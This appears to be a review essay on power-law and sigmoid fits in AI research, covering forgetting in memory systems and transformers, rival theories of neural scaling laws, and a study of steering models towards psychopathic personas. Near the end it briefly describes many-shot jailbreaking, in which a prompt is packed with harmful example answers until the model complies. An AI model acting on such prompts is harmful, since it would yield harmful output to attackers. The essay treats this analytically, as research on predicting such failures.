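They attribute MiniLM's failures to its low effective dimensionality, meaning that nearly all the variation among its vectors lies in about 16 directions, which leaves little room to keep memories apart. But the larger BGE-large model also has about 16 by the same measure, and at its full size it barely forgot, with an exponent of 0.002 despite 40,000 competitors, so something else must account for much of the difference.

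### Single facts and their average

In a companion paper, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, derived a forgetting curve from competition. Suppose competitors arrive at a rate proportional to t^(−a), so that they become rarer with time, and each has the same small chance of blocking a given fact. The chance that the fact is still accessible is then

R(t) = e^(−c·t^(1−a))

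This is a stretched exponential, the same curve as the Weibull in the previous section. The constant c is larger for facts with more close neighbours. If the density of c across facts is proportional to c^(s−1) near zero, the average over facts eventually follows a power law with exponent s(1 − a).

From the spacing of related sentences in Wikipedia, they estimated a at 0.459, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.54 if s is 1 and 0.43 if s is 0.8. That range includes the 0.44 they measured in a vector database and the 0.48 they measured in a memory organised as a network of related facts. However, the prediction is precise only if s is known. The measured exponents also come from averages, so they do not confirm that single facts follow stretched exponentials. In addition, the database still used the built-in decay term, with β set to make the result match the earlier 0.46.

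A language model gave a different curve. When Barman and colleagues put the facts in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, it answered almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competing facts and almost always failed with more than 200. They fitted a sigmoid,

R(n) = 1/(1 + e^(0.03(n − 120)))

where n is the number of competitors, and called the drop a phase transition. But in this equation each competitor lowers the log-odds by the same 0.03, so nothing special happens at 120. The rounded values also give 89% at 50 competitors and 65% at 100, which is a gentler decline than the one they describe. More importantly, n counts competitors, while a forgetting curve has time on that axis. The sigmoid and the power law therefore can't show that one system forgets suddenly and another gradually, because they measure different things.

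### How a prompt's influence fades

A language model's prompt stays available as the model writes, but the prompt's influence can fade. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured this fading in the hidden states of several small models. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network holds for a token (a word or part of a word) after each layer.

Xiang put the same human-written passage after both prompts in each pair, so that any difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts rather than from the text that followed them. Some pairs differed in one word, while others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. The difference in hidden states fell roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt.

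In layer 11 of the 12-layer model Pythia-160m, the exponent α averaged 0.36 before training and 0.66 afterwards, so training made the prompt's effect fade faster. Under a power law with these exponents, 22% of the difference at 16 tokens would remain at 1,024 tokens in the untrained network, and 6% in the trained one. A bigger change to the prompt made the difference larger but hardly altered how fast it fell. In the trained model, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

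Part of the fall comes from how Xiang averaged the results. The main measure averages the differences across eight passages, so differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Measured by size alone, the difference in the deeper layers of the trained model fell with an exponent of 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 by the main measure.

### Dilution and relay

The models in this experiment are transformers, in which each token draws information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The attention weights add up to 1. If a token divides its attention equally, a prompt of P tokens receives the share

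P/(P + t)

With a prompt of 30 tokens, this share is 50% at t = 30, 10% at t = 270 and 1% at t = 2,970. Xiang calls this dilution. The share eventually falls as 1/t, but it falls more slowly at first. A power law fitted between 16 and 1,024 tokens therefore gives an exponent below 1. In the first layer of untrained Pythia, the exponent was 0.73. The formula describes this layer very well, and fitting it to the larger Pythia-1b gave a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, against a true average of 25.7. The fitted prompt length corresponds to an identifiable part of the system, as Kaplan and Craver require of an explanation.

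Deeper layers forget more slowly because of an effect Xiang calls relay. After the first layer, the tokens that follow the prompt already carry a trace of it, so in the second layer a later token can pick up that trace from them as well as from the prompt itself. The same happens in each further layer. Xiang found an exact solution for a simplified version in which attention is uniform and each layer passes on the trace with a fixed strength, or gain. With a 30-token prompt and a gain of 0.66 in both layers, the difference at t = 970 is 6% of its value at t = 30 in the first layer and 11% in the second.

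With one gain fitted for nearly every layer, this model reproduced the curves for 15 layers of untrained Pythia-1b with R² of at least 0.992. It did not describe the first layers of untrained Qwen2.5, which has a different architecture.

### What the controls exclude

The prompt fades even in untrained networks, whose weights are random and contain no information about language. This is evidence against the decay originating in what models learn from natural text, where statistical connections between distant words also weaken roughly as a power law. Xiang also replaced the passages with sentences in random order, which removes any structure longer than a sentence. The table shows the effect on α in layer 11 of Pythia-160m, along with the effect of two changes to attention. The first row uses prompts that differ in one word, and the others average over four kinds of pair.

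| Change | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| Extra attention to the prompt | 0.35 → 0.06 | 0.65 → 0.25 |
| Extra attention to later tokens | not given | 0.65 → 0.53 |

Shuffling the text did not change the untrained network's curve, so long-range structure in the text can't explain it. In the trained network, the prompt's effect faded more slowly when the text was incoherent. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers something more relevant to attend to, but did not test this.

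For the second row, Xiang added a bias of log((q + 1)/P) to the attention scores for prompt tokens, where q is the position of the attending token. This multiplies the prompt's weight by a factor that grows in proportion to the text's length, which roughly cancels dilution. Forgetting almost disappeared in the untrained network and slowed greatly in the trained one. A stronger version, calibrated separately for each part of the attention mechanism, stopped the decay in the trained network too. But it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by at least 140%.

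The third row is a control for general disruption. An equally strong bias towards tokens just after the prompt raised perplexity by 10%, compared with 16% for the bias towards the prompt, but had a much smaller effect on α. It had some effect on α because those tokens already carry a trace of the prompt.

These results are good evidence that dilution causes the decay in untrained networks, where a bias calculated from the prompt's length and the token's position removes nearly all of the decay. The argument is weaker for trained networks, because extra attention would strengthen the prompt's influence whatever had weakened it, including a learned preference for recent text. Xiang's claim that no second mechanism is needed is therefore slightly too strong.

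### Why the theorem does not give the exponent

Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the difference at the last of L layers is at most

C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1)/t

where C depends on the network but not on t. The difference must therefore eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, or faster. It is tempting to treat the measured power laws as confirmation, but the bound is far too loose for that. With 12 layers and t = 1,000, the factor (L + ln t)^(L−1) alone is about 10¹⁴.

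The constant C is also large, because the proof must allow for very uneven attention. Xiang estimates that the bound becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between a token's highest and lowest attention scores. In untrained Pythia-160m, Δ is typically about 2. After training, it is 17 or 18 in the early layers. For a 30-token prompt, t would then have to be far above 700 million, but the measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore compatible with exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 but also with many others, and Xiang has no quantitative model that predicts values in that range.

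The theorem and the main measurements also hold the text fixed. When the models wrote freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from text around 512 tokens later, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, where guessing would give 50%. The prompt had influenced the first words, which influenced the rest. A prompt's direct trace in the hidden states can therefore fade while its effect on behaviour continues. Dilution is one possible reason why early evidence in a prompt might count for less than later evidence, but a fading curve of answers would not establish that dilution is the cause.

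### Forgetting during training

Researchers also say that a network forgets when training changes its weights so that it loses something it had learned. In 2024 Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into a language model's training text and reported that the model's memory of them declined as a power law in the number of further training steps. As in the studies of human memory, such a curve does not show what happens to a single item.

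In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs. After every pass through the data, they checked whether the network classified each training image correctly. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the images followed the pattern that a forgetting curve assumes, in which the network learns an image and then steadily loses it. The network alternated between classifying others correctly and incorrectly. Among images that the network forgot at least once, exponential fits had an average R² between −0.08 and 0, and a power law also failed to fit these images.

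Alternating between success and failure would not by itself refute a forgetting curve, because a success can follow a failure even when the chance of success is falling steadily. The R² values are stronger evidence against such a curve, since they mean that the fitted curve did no better on average than a flat line at the image's own success rate.

Although the equation was wrong, its fitted decay rates still gave some repeatable information about which images are hard to retain. Images with a high rate in one training run tended to have a high rate in another run of the same network, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. The rates agreed less between two kinds of network trained on the same images, so they don't depend only on the image.

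### Whether forgetting is one process

Forgetting in these systems is best compared by what would reverse it. In Barman and colleagues' database, the stored vectors remain, and removing competing vectors would make many facts retrievable again. In a transformer reading a long text, the prompt is still there, and extra attention to it restores its influence. When training has changed a network's weights, neither remedy works, and the network has to learn the item again. For people, the evidence favours interference as at least part of the cause, but a forgetting curve can't show whether a lost memory is gone or just hard to retrieve.

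Several processes can produce forgetting, and similar exponents do not show that two systems share the same one. Even when the mechanism stays the same, Barman and colleagues' exponent changes with the decay and noise settings, and Xiang's changes with the prompt's length and the range of t. To show that two systems forget in the same way, researchers would have to find that the same changes, such as adding competitors or redirecting attention, have the same effect on both.

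## Neural scaling laws and their rival explanations

The best-known power laws in AI describe how language models' errors shrink as developers train larger models on more text. Developers rely on these scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Theorists have proposed several quite different mechanisms that produce the same equation.

### The law and its constants

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 8% would have a loss of 2.53. The usual formula is

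L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the losses due to a limited model and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those losses shrink as N and D grow.

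In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted this formula to about 240 of DeepMind's training runs and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.36 and 0.35, which add up to 2.53. Halving the second term would take about seven times as many parameters.

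Training requires roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, known as compute. Minimising the loss for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the values above, the best model size grows as C^0.51, the best amount of data grows as C^0.49, and the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−0.18). The power law in compute therefore follows from the other two.

### Two good fits with different advice

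Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential scaling law in 2020, based on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their formula had no irreducible loss:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

N_c and D_c are constants. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula with E, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it. Each law described its own team's results well, but they gave different advice to a developer with a hundred times more compute:

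| Advice | Increase in parameters | Increase in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times | 10 times |

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling studies, describes how later researchers traced the causes of the disagreement. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both recommendations by changing how the learning rate rose at the start of training and fell afterwards, which parameters they counted, and other training settings. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a vector, out of its count.

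Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the discrepancy by changing only how they counted parameters. They trained small two-layer transformers and counted the parameters with and without embeddings. With embeddings, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate as compute (C) increased. Without them, the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. They suggest that the learning rate may matter more in deeper models.

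A rough calculation shows why the counting rule matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-layer model whose vectors have 512 numbers has about 26 million embedding parameters and 6 million others. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, it has about 102 million embedding parameters and 101 million others. The total grows sixfold, but the count without embeddings grows sixteenfold. Kaplan's rule, which leaves out embeddings, therefore gives a steeper exponent for the same models.

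### How fitting choices change the law

Leaving out E has a similarly large effect. Suppose the true loss is 2 + 1/√x, where x is the size of a model relative to the smallest one, so E is 2. A hundredfold increase in size reduces the loss from 3 to 2.1. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.5. In data from the Pythia models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting E nearly halved the exponent.

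Researchers can disagree even when they fit the same formula to the same data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce Hoffmann's fitted law from the data in the original paper. They got a data exponent of 0.37, whereas Hoffmann's team had reported 0.28. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), Li and colleagues showed that the fitted law can change substantially with the fitting algorithm, the error measure and the starting values. Yet only 28 of the 51 papers they surveyed described how the curves were fitted, and only 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50.

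Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts can differ between curves that fit the same data. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, which starts from thousands of guesses and keeps the best result. They then searched for other values of the formula's five constants that matched the data at least as well, and used them to forecast the loss at 300 times the largest training compute. Under the most pessimistic of these fits, reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic, depending on the data set.

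Some of that spread arose because the standard method missed the best fit, giving fitting errors 2% to 180% higher. But better fitting would not necessarily remove the spread. On artificial data, two sets of constants with errors within 1% of the lowest possible still gave compute requirements that differed by a factor of 75.

The exponents are therefore less certain than the curves' close fit to the data suggests, so it is harder to test a theory by checking whether it predicts the right exponent.

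### Covering a data manifold

A data manifold is a surface with few dimensions on which data lie, within a space that has many more. Photographs of one face may contain a million pixels each, but a few numbers for the angle and lighting could distinguish them. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) proposed that a network divides this surface into small regions and uses a simple approximation in each.

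If the manifold has d dimensions and the network can afford N regions, each region has a side of length s = N^(−1/d). Using one constant value per region gives an error proportional to s, so the squared error falls as s², or N^(−2/d). Allowing the approximation to slope within each region reduces the error to about s² and the squared error to s⁴. The predicted exponent is then

α ≈ 4/d

For d = 8, halving the side of every region takes 256 times as many parameters and makes the loss 16 times smaller.

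The theory would fail if the exponent did not vary with the dimension d as predicted. Researchers can estimate d independently, using the distances between neighbouring vectors in the network's last hidden layer. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, which let them vary d, and the results supported the prediction. They also tested image classifiers. For language models, the dimension was so large and uncertain that they could give only a lower bound.

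The predicted number of dimensions for language also depends on which fit one accepts. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the refitted exponent of 0.347 implies about 12. A lower bound of 30 dimensions, for example, would be compatible with Kaplan's exponent but not the refitted one.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assumed instead that a network learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. They call these skills quanta. If the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the network has learned the first n, the loss above its minimum is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

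Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, the assumption is that the network must see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D examples then has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted, so here too the equation for the average did not describe how individual subtasks were learned.

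The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's weights would have to change to improve each prediction, assuming that tokens in a group rely on the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while their theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more. Any parameter exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44 would therefore have passed, including both Kaplan's value and the refitted one, so the test could hardly have failed. They also found that the loss on most individual tokens improved gradually with model size, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

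The link between the two exponents is a better test, because it requires β = α/(1 + α) without any measurement of skills. The table applies it to two of Barkeshli and colleagues' fits:

| Training runs | Fitted α | Predicted β | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's models | 0.347 | 0.258 | 0.367 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.365 | 0.267 | 0.503 |

The predicted data exponent is too low in both cases. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too, and proposes a variant in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. The variant keeps discrete skills but changes the assumption about how long each one takes to learn. The failed prediction is therefore stronger evidence against the original model than against discrete skills in general.

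### Packing features into too few dimensions

A language model must represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, using vectors with at most a few thousand numbers. There are too few perpendicular directions to give each feature its own. Models can instead give features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, but each active feature then slightly activates others.

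Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived a scaling law from this interference. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlaps of a vector of length 1 with m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. When many vectors spread out evenly, their squared overlaps with one another also average about 1/m. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the width m halves this part of the loss. The exponent for width is therefore 1 unless the frequencies of the features are very uneven.

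Without superposition, the network represents the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is then the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the discrete-skills model, and it follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

They tested this contrast in a small network that had to compress and reconstruct lists of features. They varied the amount of superposition without changing the data, by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law whether the feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. With weak superposition, only power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss. This experiment is more persuasive than another good fit because it changes the proposed cause directly, at least for the small network.

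For real language models the support is indirect. In four families of open models, Liu and colleagues found that the squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and that the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but not within the stated error. Randomly chosen vectors would also have squared overlaps of 1/m, so this scaling shows that interference exists but not that it limits performance. The larger models were deeper as well as wider, and the researchers had to assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks in a similar way. They did not vary superposition in a language model, which would be the natural next test.

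### Scaling without power laws in the data

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as the one in word frequencies. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain why the data follow a power law, since many processes produce power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the loss can follow a power law without one in the data.

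In one study, researchers built a random network of 8,192 points, each linked to about 13 others, and generated sequences by moving from point to point at random. All the points were about equally common in these sequences, and so were the moves between them. The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws in model size and data. The best exponential fits had a mean squared error about 7 times that of the power-law fits for model size and about 24 times for data.

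This result refutes the claim that scaling laws require power laws in the data. The discrete-skills model in its original form can't explain the result, because it needs some skills to be much rarer than others. The manifold theory is also hard to apply, because the data points are separate symbols with no obvious surface on which they vary continuously. The superposition theory is less affected, because it doesn't need uneven frequencies. But the experiment shows only that the same curve can arise in another way. Language does contain power laws, and they may still shape how language models scale.

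Ordinary sampling error is one such route. If a program learned the random walk by counting moves, the errors in its estimated probabilities would be proportional to 1/√D. Near the optimum, the loss depends on the square of those errors, so it would fall as 1/D. The transformers' data exponent was 0.75 rather than 1, so counting does not fully explain their learning either.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language:

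| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With natural language and similar training settings, the parameter exponent was also about 0.5. The curve remained a power law despite large changes in the data, but the parameter exponent halved. A theory that explains only why the curve is a power law doesn't explain that change in the exponent.

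The theories may also be compatible. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a mathematical model of data in which discrete subtasks and a dominant manifold appear as two regimes of the same system.

### Two theories that predict different exponents

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−ρ). The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. As the number of preceding tokens n grows, the remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

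With D training tokens, sampling noise in a correlation is about D^(−1/2). A network can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^(−ρ) equals that noise, so its useful context grows as D^(1/(2ρ)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above its minimum falls as

D^(−γ/(2ρ))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, γ was 0.325 and ρ was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions were consistent with the measured learning curves, and Cagnetta and colleagues had not fitted either one to those curves. They did estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, but different architectures gave nearly the same value.

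A further test of the theory used a separate learning curve for each context length. When rescaled using γ and ρ, the curves fell on top of one another, as the theory predicts. A theory that matched the exponent only by luck would probably have failed this test. However, the useful contexts in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens long, and today's models use far more.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data hardly affect the exponents. They combine the 1/m law for width with a 1/ℓ law for the number of layers ℓ, which they justify by arguing that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The parameter count N is about 12m²ℓ, so the loss is lowest if m/ℓ stays constant as N grows. N then grows as m³, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time, because the softmax function, which turns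 a network's scores into probabilities, slows learning in a regular way as the network becomes confident. If every training step uses new text, data and time increase together, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

These values are close to the 0.347 and 0.367 from DeepMind's runs. When Liu and Gore left the time exponent free for four Pythia models, they obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their evidence for width and depth is weaker, because they fitted three constants to six points on the Pythia models and acknowledge that the range of sizes was limited. The two-layer transformers also fit the theory less well. At a fixed depth, N grows between m and m², so a 1/m law implies a parameter exponent between 0.5 and 1, but Barkeshli and colleagues measured an average of 0.35 in one set of runs on natural language. Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models, so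 this result may not refute it.

Liu and Gore try to reconcile their exponent of 1/3 with the lower exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues. They suggest that data statistics matter early in training, while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that softmax dominates later. The two groups also measured different things, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by a fixed amount of text. A fair test would be to train the same large models in the same way on several collections of text with different values of γ/(2ρ). The exponents should follow those values if language statistics control them, and stay near 1/3 if softmax does.

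### Planning without a mechanism

A developer comparing designs within the range of sizes already tested needs only an accurate scaling law and doesn't have to settle this dispute. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the Chinchilla formula with a neural network fitted to the same runs, the error on held-out runs fell by almost half. Yet the recommended scaling barely changed, with the best model size growing with compute as C^0.48 instead of C^0.51. Small design mistakes near the optimum also add little loss. Liu and Gore calculate that width-to-depth ratios from about 20 to 180 would add less than 5% to the reducible loss.

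Forecasts far beyond that range are riskier. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a law can be extended, and only 13 of the 51 papers had trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Knowing the mechanism could help identify when the formula should change. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the discrete-skills model to derive a law for training repeatedly on a limited amount of text. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is. The Chinchilla formula has no such dependence because it adds separate terms for model size and data.

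A good forecast of the average loss may also be little help in predicting particular abilities. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model learned to multiply and its loss on those tokens fell by 5, its average loss would fall by only 0.00005. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu et al., 2026) reports that as models grow and the average loss falls smoothly, performance improves on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for forecasts based on a sigmoid of the loss. It did better because it used details that the average discards, and it did not require a theory of how models acquire abilities.

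### When indifference to mechanism is informative

Physicists have good reason to take a law seriously even when many mechanisms obey it. Near the critical point, where a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as a power of the gap between the temperature and its critical value. The magnetisation of certain magnets falls to zero with the same exponent, although magnets and fluids consist of very different parts. Physicists call such a group of systems a universality class. They can explain why the microscopic details stop mattering and which features, such as the number of spatial dimensions, still matter.

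If neural networks form such classes, developers could use an exponent to judge which changes are worth trying. Liu and Gore cite evidence that Muon, a newer training algorithm, speeds up learning by a roughly constant factor but leaves the exponent similar. They think most improvements to data and architecture will also change only the coefficients, and that a better exponent would require something more fundamental. Such a law would be evidence about what the networks have in common, such as softmax, but would reveal almost nothing about how their internal workings differ.

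The comparison with physics is still mostly a proposal, because researchers disagree about what belongs in a class. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures share an exponent for a given text, but that it changes with the text. Liu and Gore expect it to stay the same across a wide range of texts too. As with Ross's neurons, the explanation would have to come from a proof that the details don't matter, which similar fitted exponents don't provide. Some details may well matter. When Barkeshli and colleagues changed how the initial weights and learning rates depended on width, the parameter exponent for natural language rose from about 0.35 to 0.5. They call this result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

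## Sigmoid curves read as belief in language models

A language model can start answering questions as a psychopath would, without further training, if its prompt contains enough examples of such answers. The probability that it answers this way rises along an S-shaped curve as examples are added. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, interpret the curve as a change in what the model believes. They derived an equation from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, and it predicted the models' answers closely. They concluded that prompts and direct changes to a model's internal activations work through "a common Bayesian mechanism".

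### The questions and the two interventions

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. Each set concerns one persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks the model whether it would say such a thing. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest.

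The first intervention is in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues put N questions with the persona's answers into the prompt, followed by a new question, and varied N from 0 to 128. The second is activation steering. They averaged the model's activations over answers that fit the persona, then subtracted the average over answers that don't. They added m times this difference to the activations in one layer while the model was running. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

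They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They calculated the probability of the persona's answer from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

In another task, unrelated to personas, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples in the prompt rotated the labels, so that good news might be labelled "negative". The steering vector pointed from the normal labels to the rotated ones, and the researchers measured the probability of the rotated label.

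### From prior odds to a sigmoid

Suppose that the persona either applies or doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the persona applies. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The log prior odds are a constant, b. For the second term, the log likelihood ratio, Bigelow and colleagues first assume that every example that fits the persona multiplies the odds by the same factor, which would make the term grow in proportion to N. They then multiply it by a discount, N^(−α), because earlier studies had found that extra examples help less and less. The term becomes γN^(1−α), where γ sets its overall weight.

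For steering, they assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. They also assume that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations v, which we can write as w·v plus a constant. Adding m times the steering vector d to v then adds m(w·d) to the log-odds. Since w·d doesn't depend on the prompt, we can replace it with a constant, a. Putting the terms together gives

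p = σ(a·m + b + γN^(1−α))

where p is the probability of the persona's answer. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite signs, but this form agrees with the final model.) Bigelow and colleagues interpret a·m as a change in the prior, because it is the same whatever the prompt contains.

The persona's answer becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

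N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + √N. Without steering, the crossover is at 16 examples. It moves to 9 when m is 1 and to 25 when m is −1.

| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 49 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

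Raising m by 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but this raises the probability by only 3 percentage points when there are no examples and by 23 points when there are 16. A small amount of steering can therefore have a large effect near the crossover. Predicting the crossover could be useful for safety, because attackers sometimes fill a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model starts to give them too, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking.

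### How close the fit is

Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 values of N with 29 values of m, which gave 725 average probabilities for each model and persona. Each average covered 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples. They repeatedly set aside the data for about three neighbouring steering sizes, fitted the four free parameters to the rest and predicted the probabilities they had set aside.

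| Experiment | r, held-out probabilities | r, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits that models already show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not given |
| Rotated sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

Four parameters can't overfit 725 values by much, so the equation summarises the data well. But the test was fairly easy, because it held out only steering sizes, never numbers of examples, and most of the held-out sizes lay between sizes used in the fit. For example, if 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 were held out, the fit still used data for 0 and 0.4.

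A correlation of 0.98 is also easier to reach than it sounds when most probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose we sample the unsteered curve from the worked example at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 examples. A step function that is 0 below the crossover at 16 examples, 0.5 at the crossover and 1 above it correlates with that curve at 0.98. The Hill equation with an exponent of 2, in which the log-odds rise with the logarithm of N instead of the square root of N, correlates at 0.999. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence about the exact shape of the rise.

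Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They asked language models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, would improve the situation, and fitted a sigmoid to the share of "Yes" answers as a function of the tool's benefit. A step function, which depends only on whether the tool helps, predicted held-out answers just as well. In 9 of the 21 models whose crossover they could estimate well, the measured share of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so the crossover existed only on the fitted curve.

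### What the additive rule adds

The best evidence for the account of Bigelow and colleagues is that examples and steering have additive effects on the log-odds. The effects could easily have combined differently. For example, steering might have acted like extra examples, with m = 1 equivalent to nine examples and log-odds of −4 + √(N + 9m). At m = 1, this rule and the additive one both give a probability of 73% with 16 examples in the prompt, but with no examples the additive rule gives 5% and this one gives 27%. A single equation, with *a* held fixed, closely fitted the whole range of N and m, which suggests that steering changes the log-odds by roughly the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

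The experiment also goes further than most of the curve fits in earlier sections because it changes something inside the system. A curve of answers against N would not measure the model's activations. The researchers altered the activations in a chosen direction, and the answers changed by a predictable amount. This shows that an internal state can cause the answers, which is part of what a claim of belief in the representational sense requires. It does not show that examples in the prompt work by moving the activations in the same direction.

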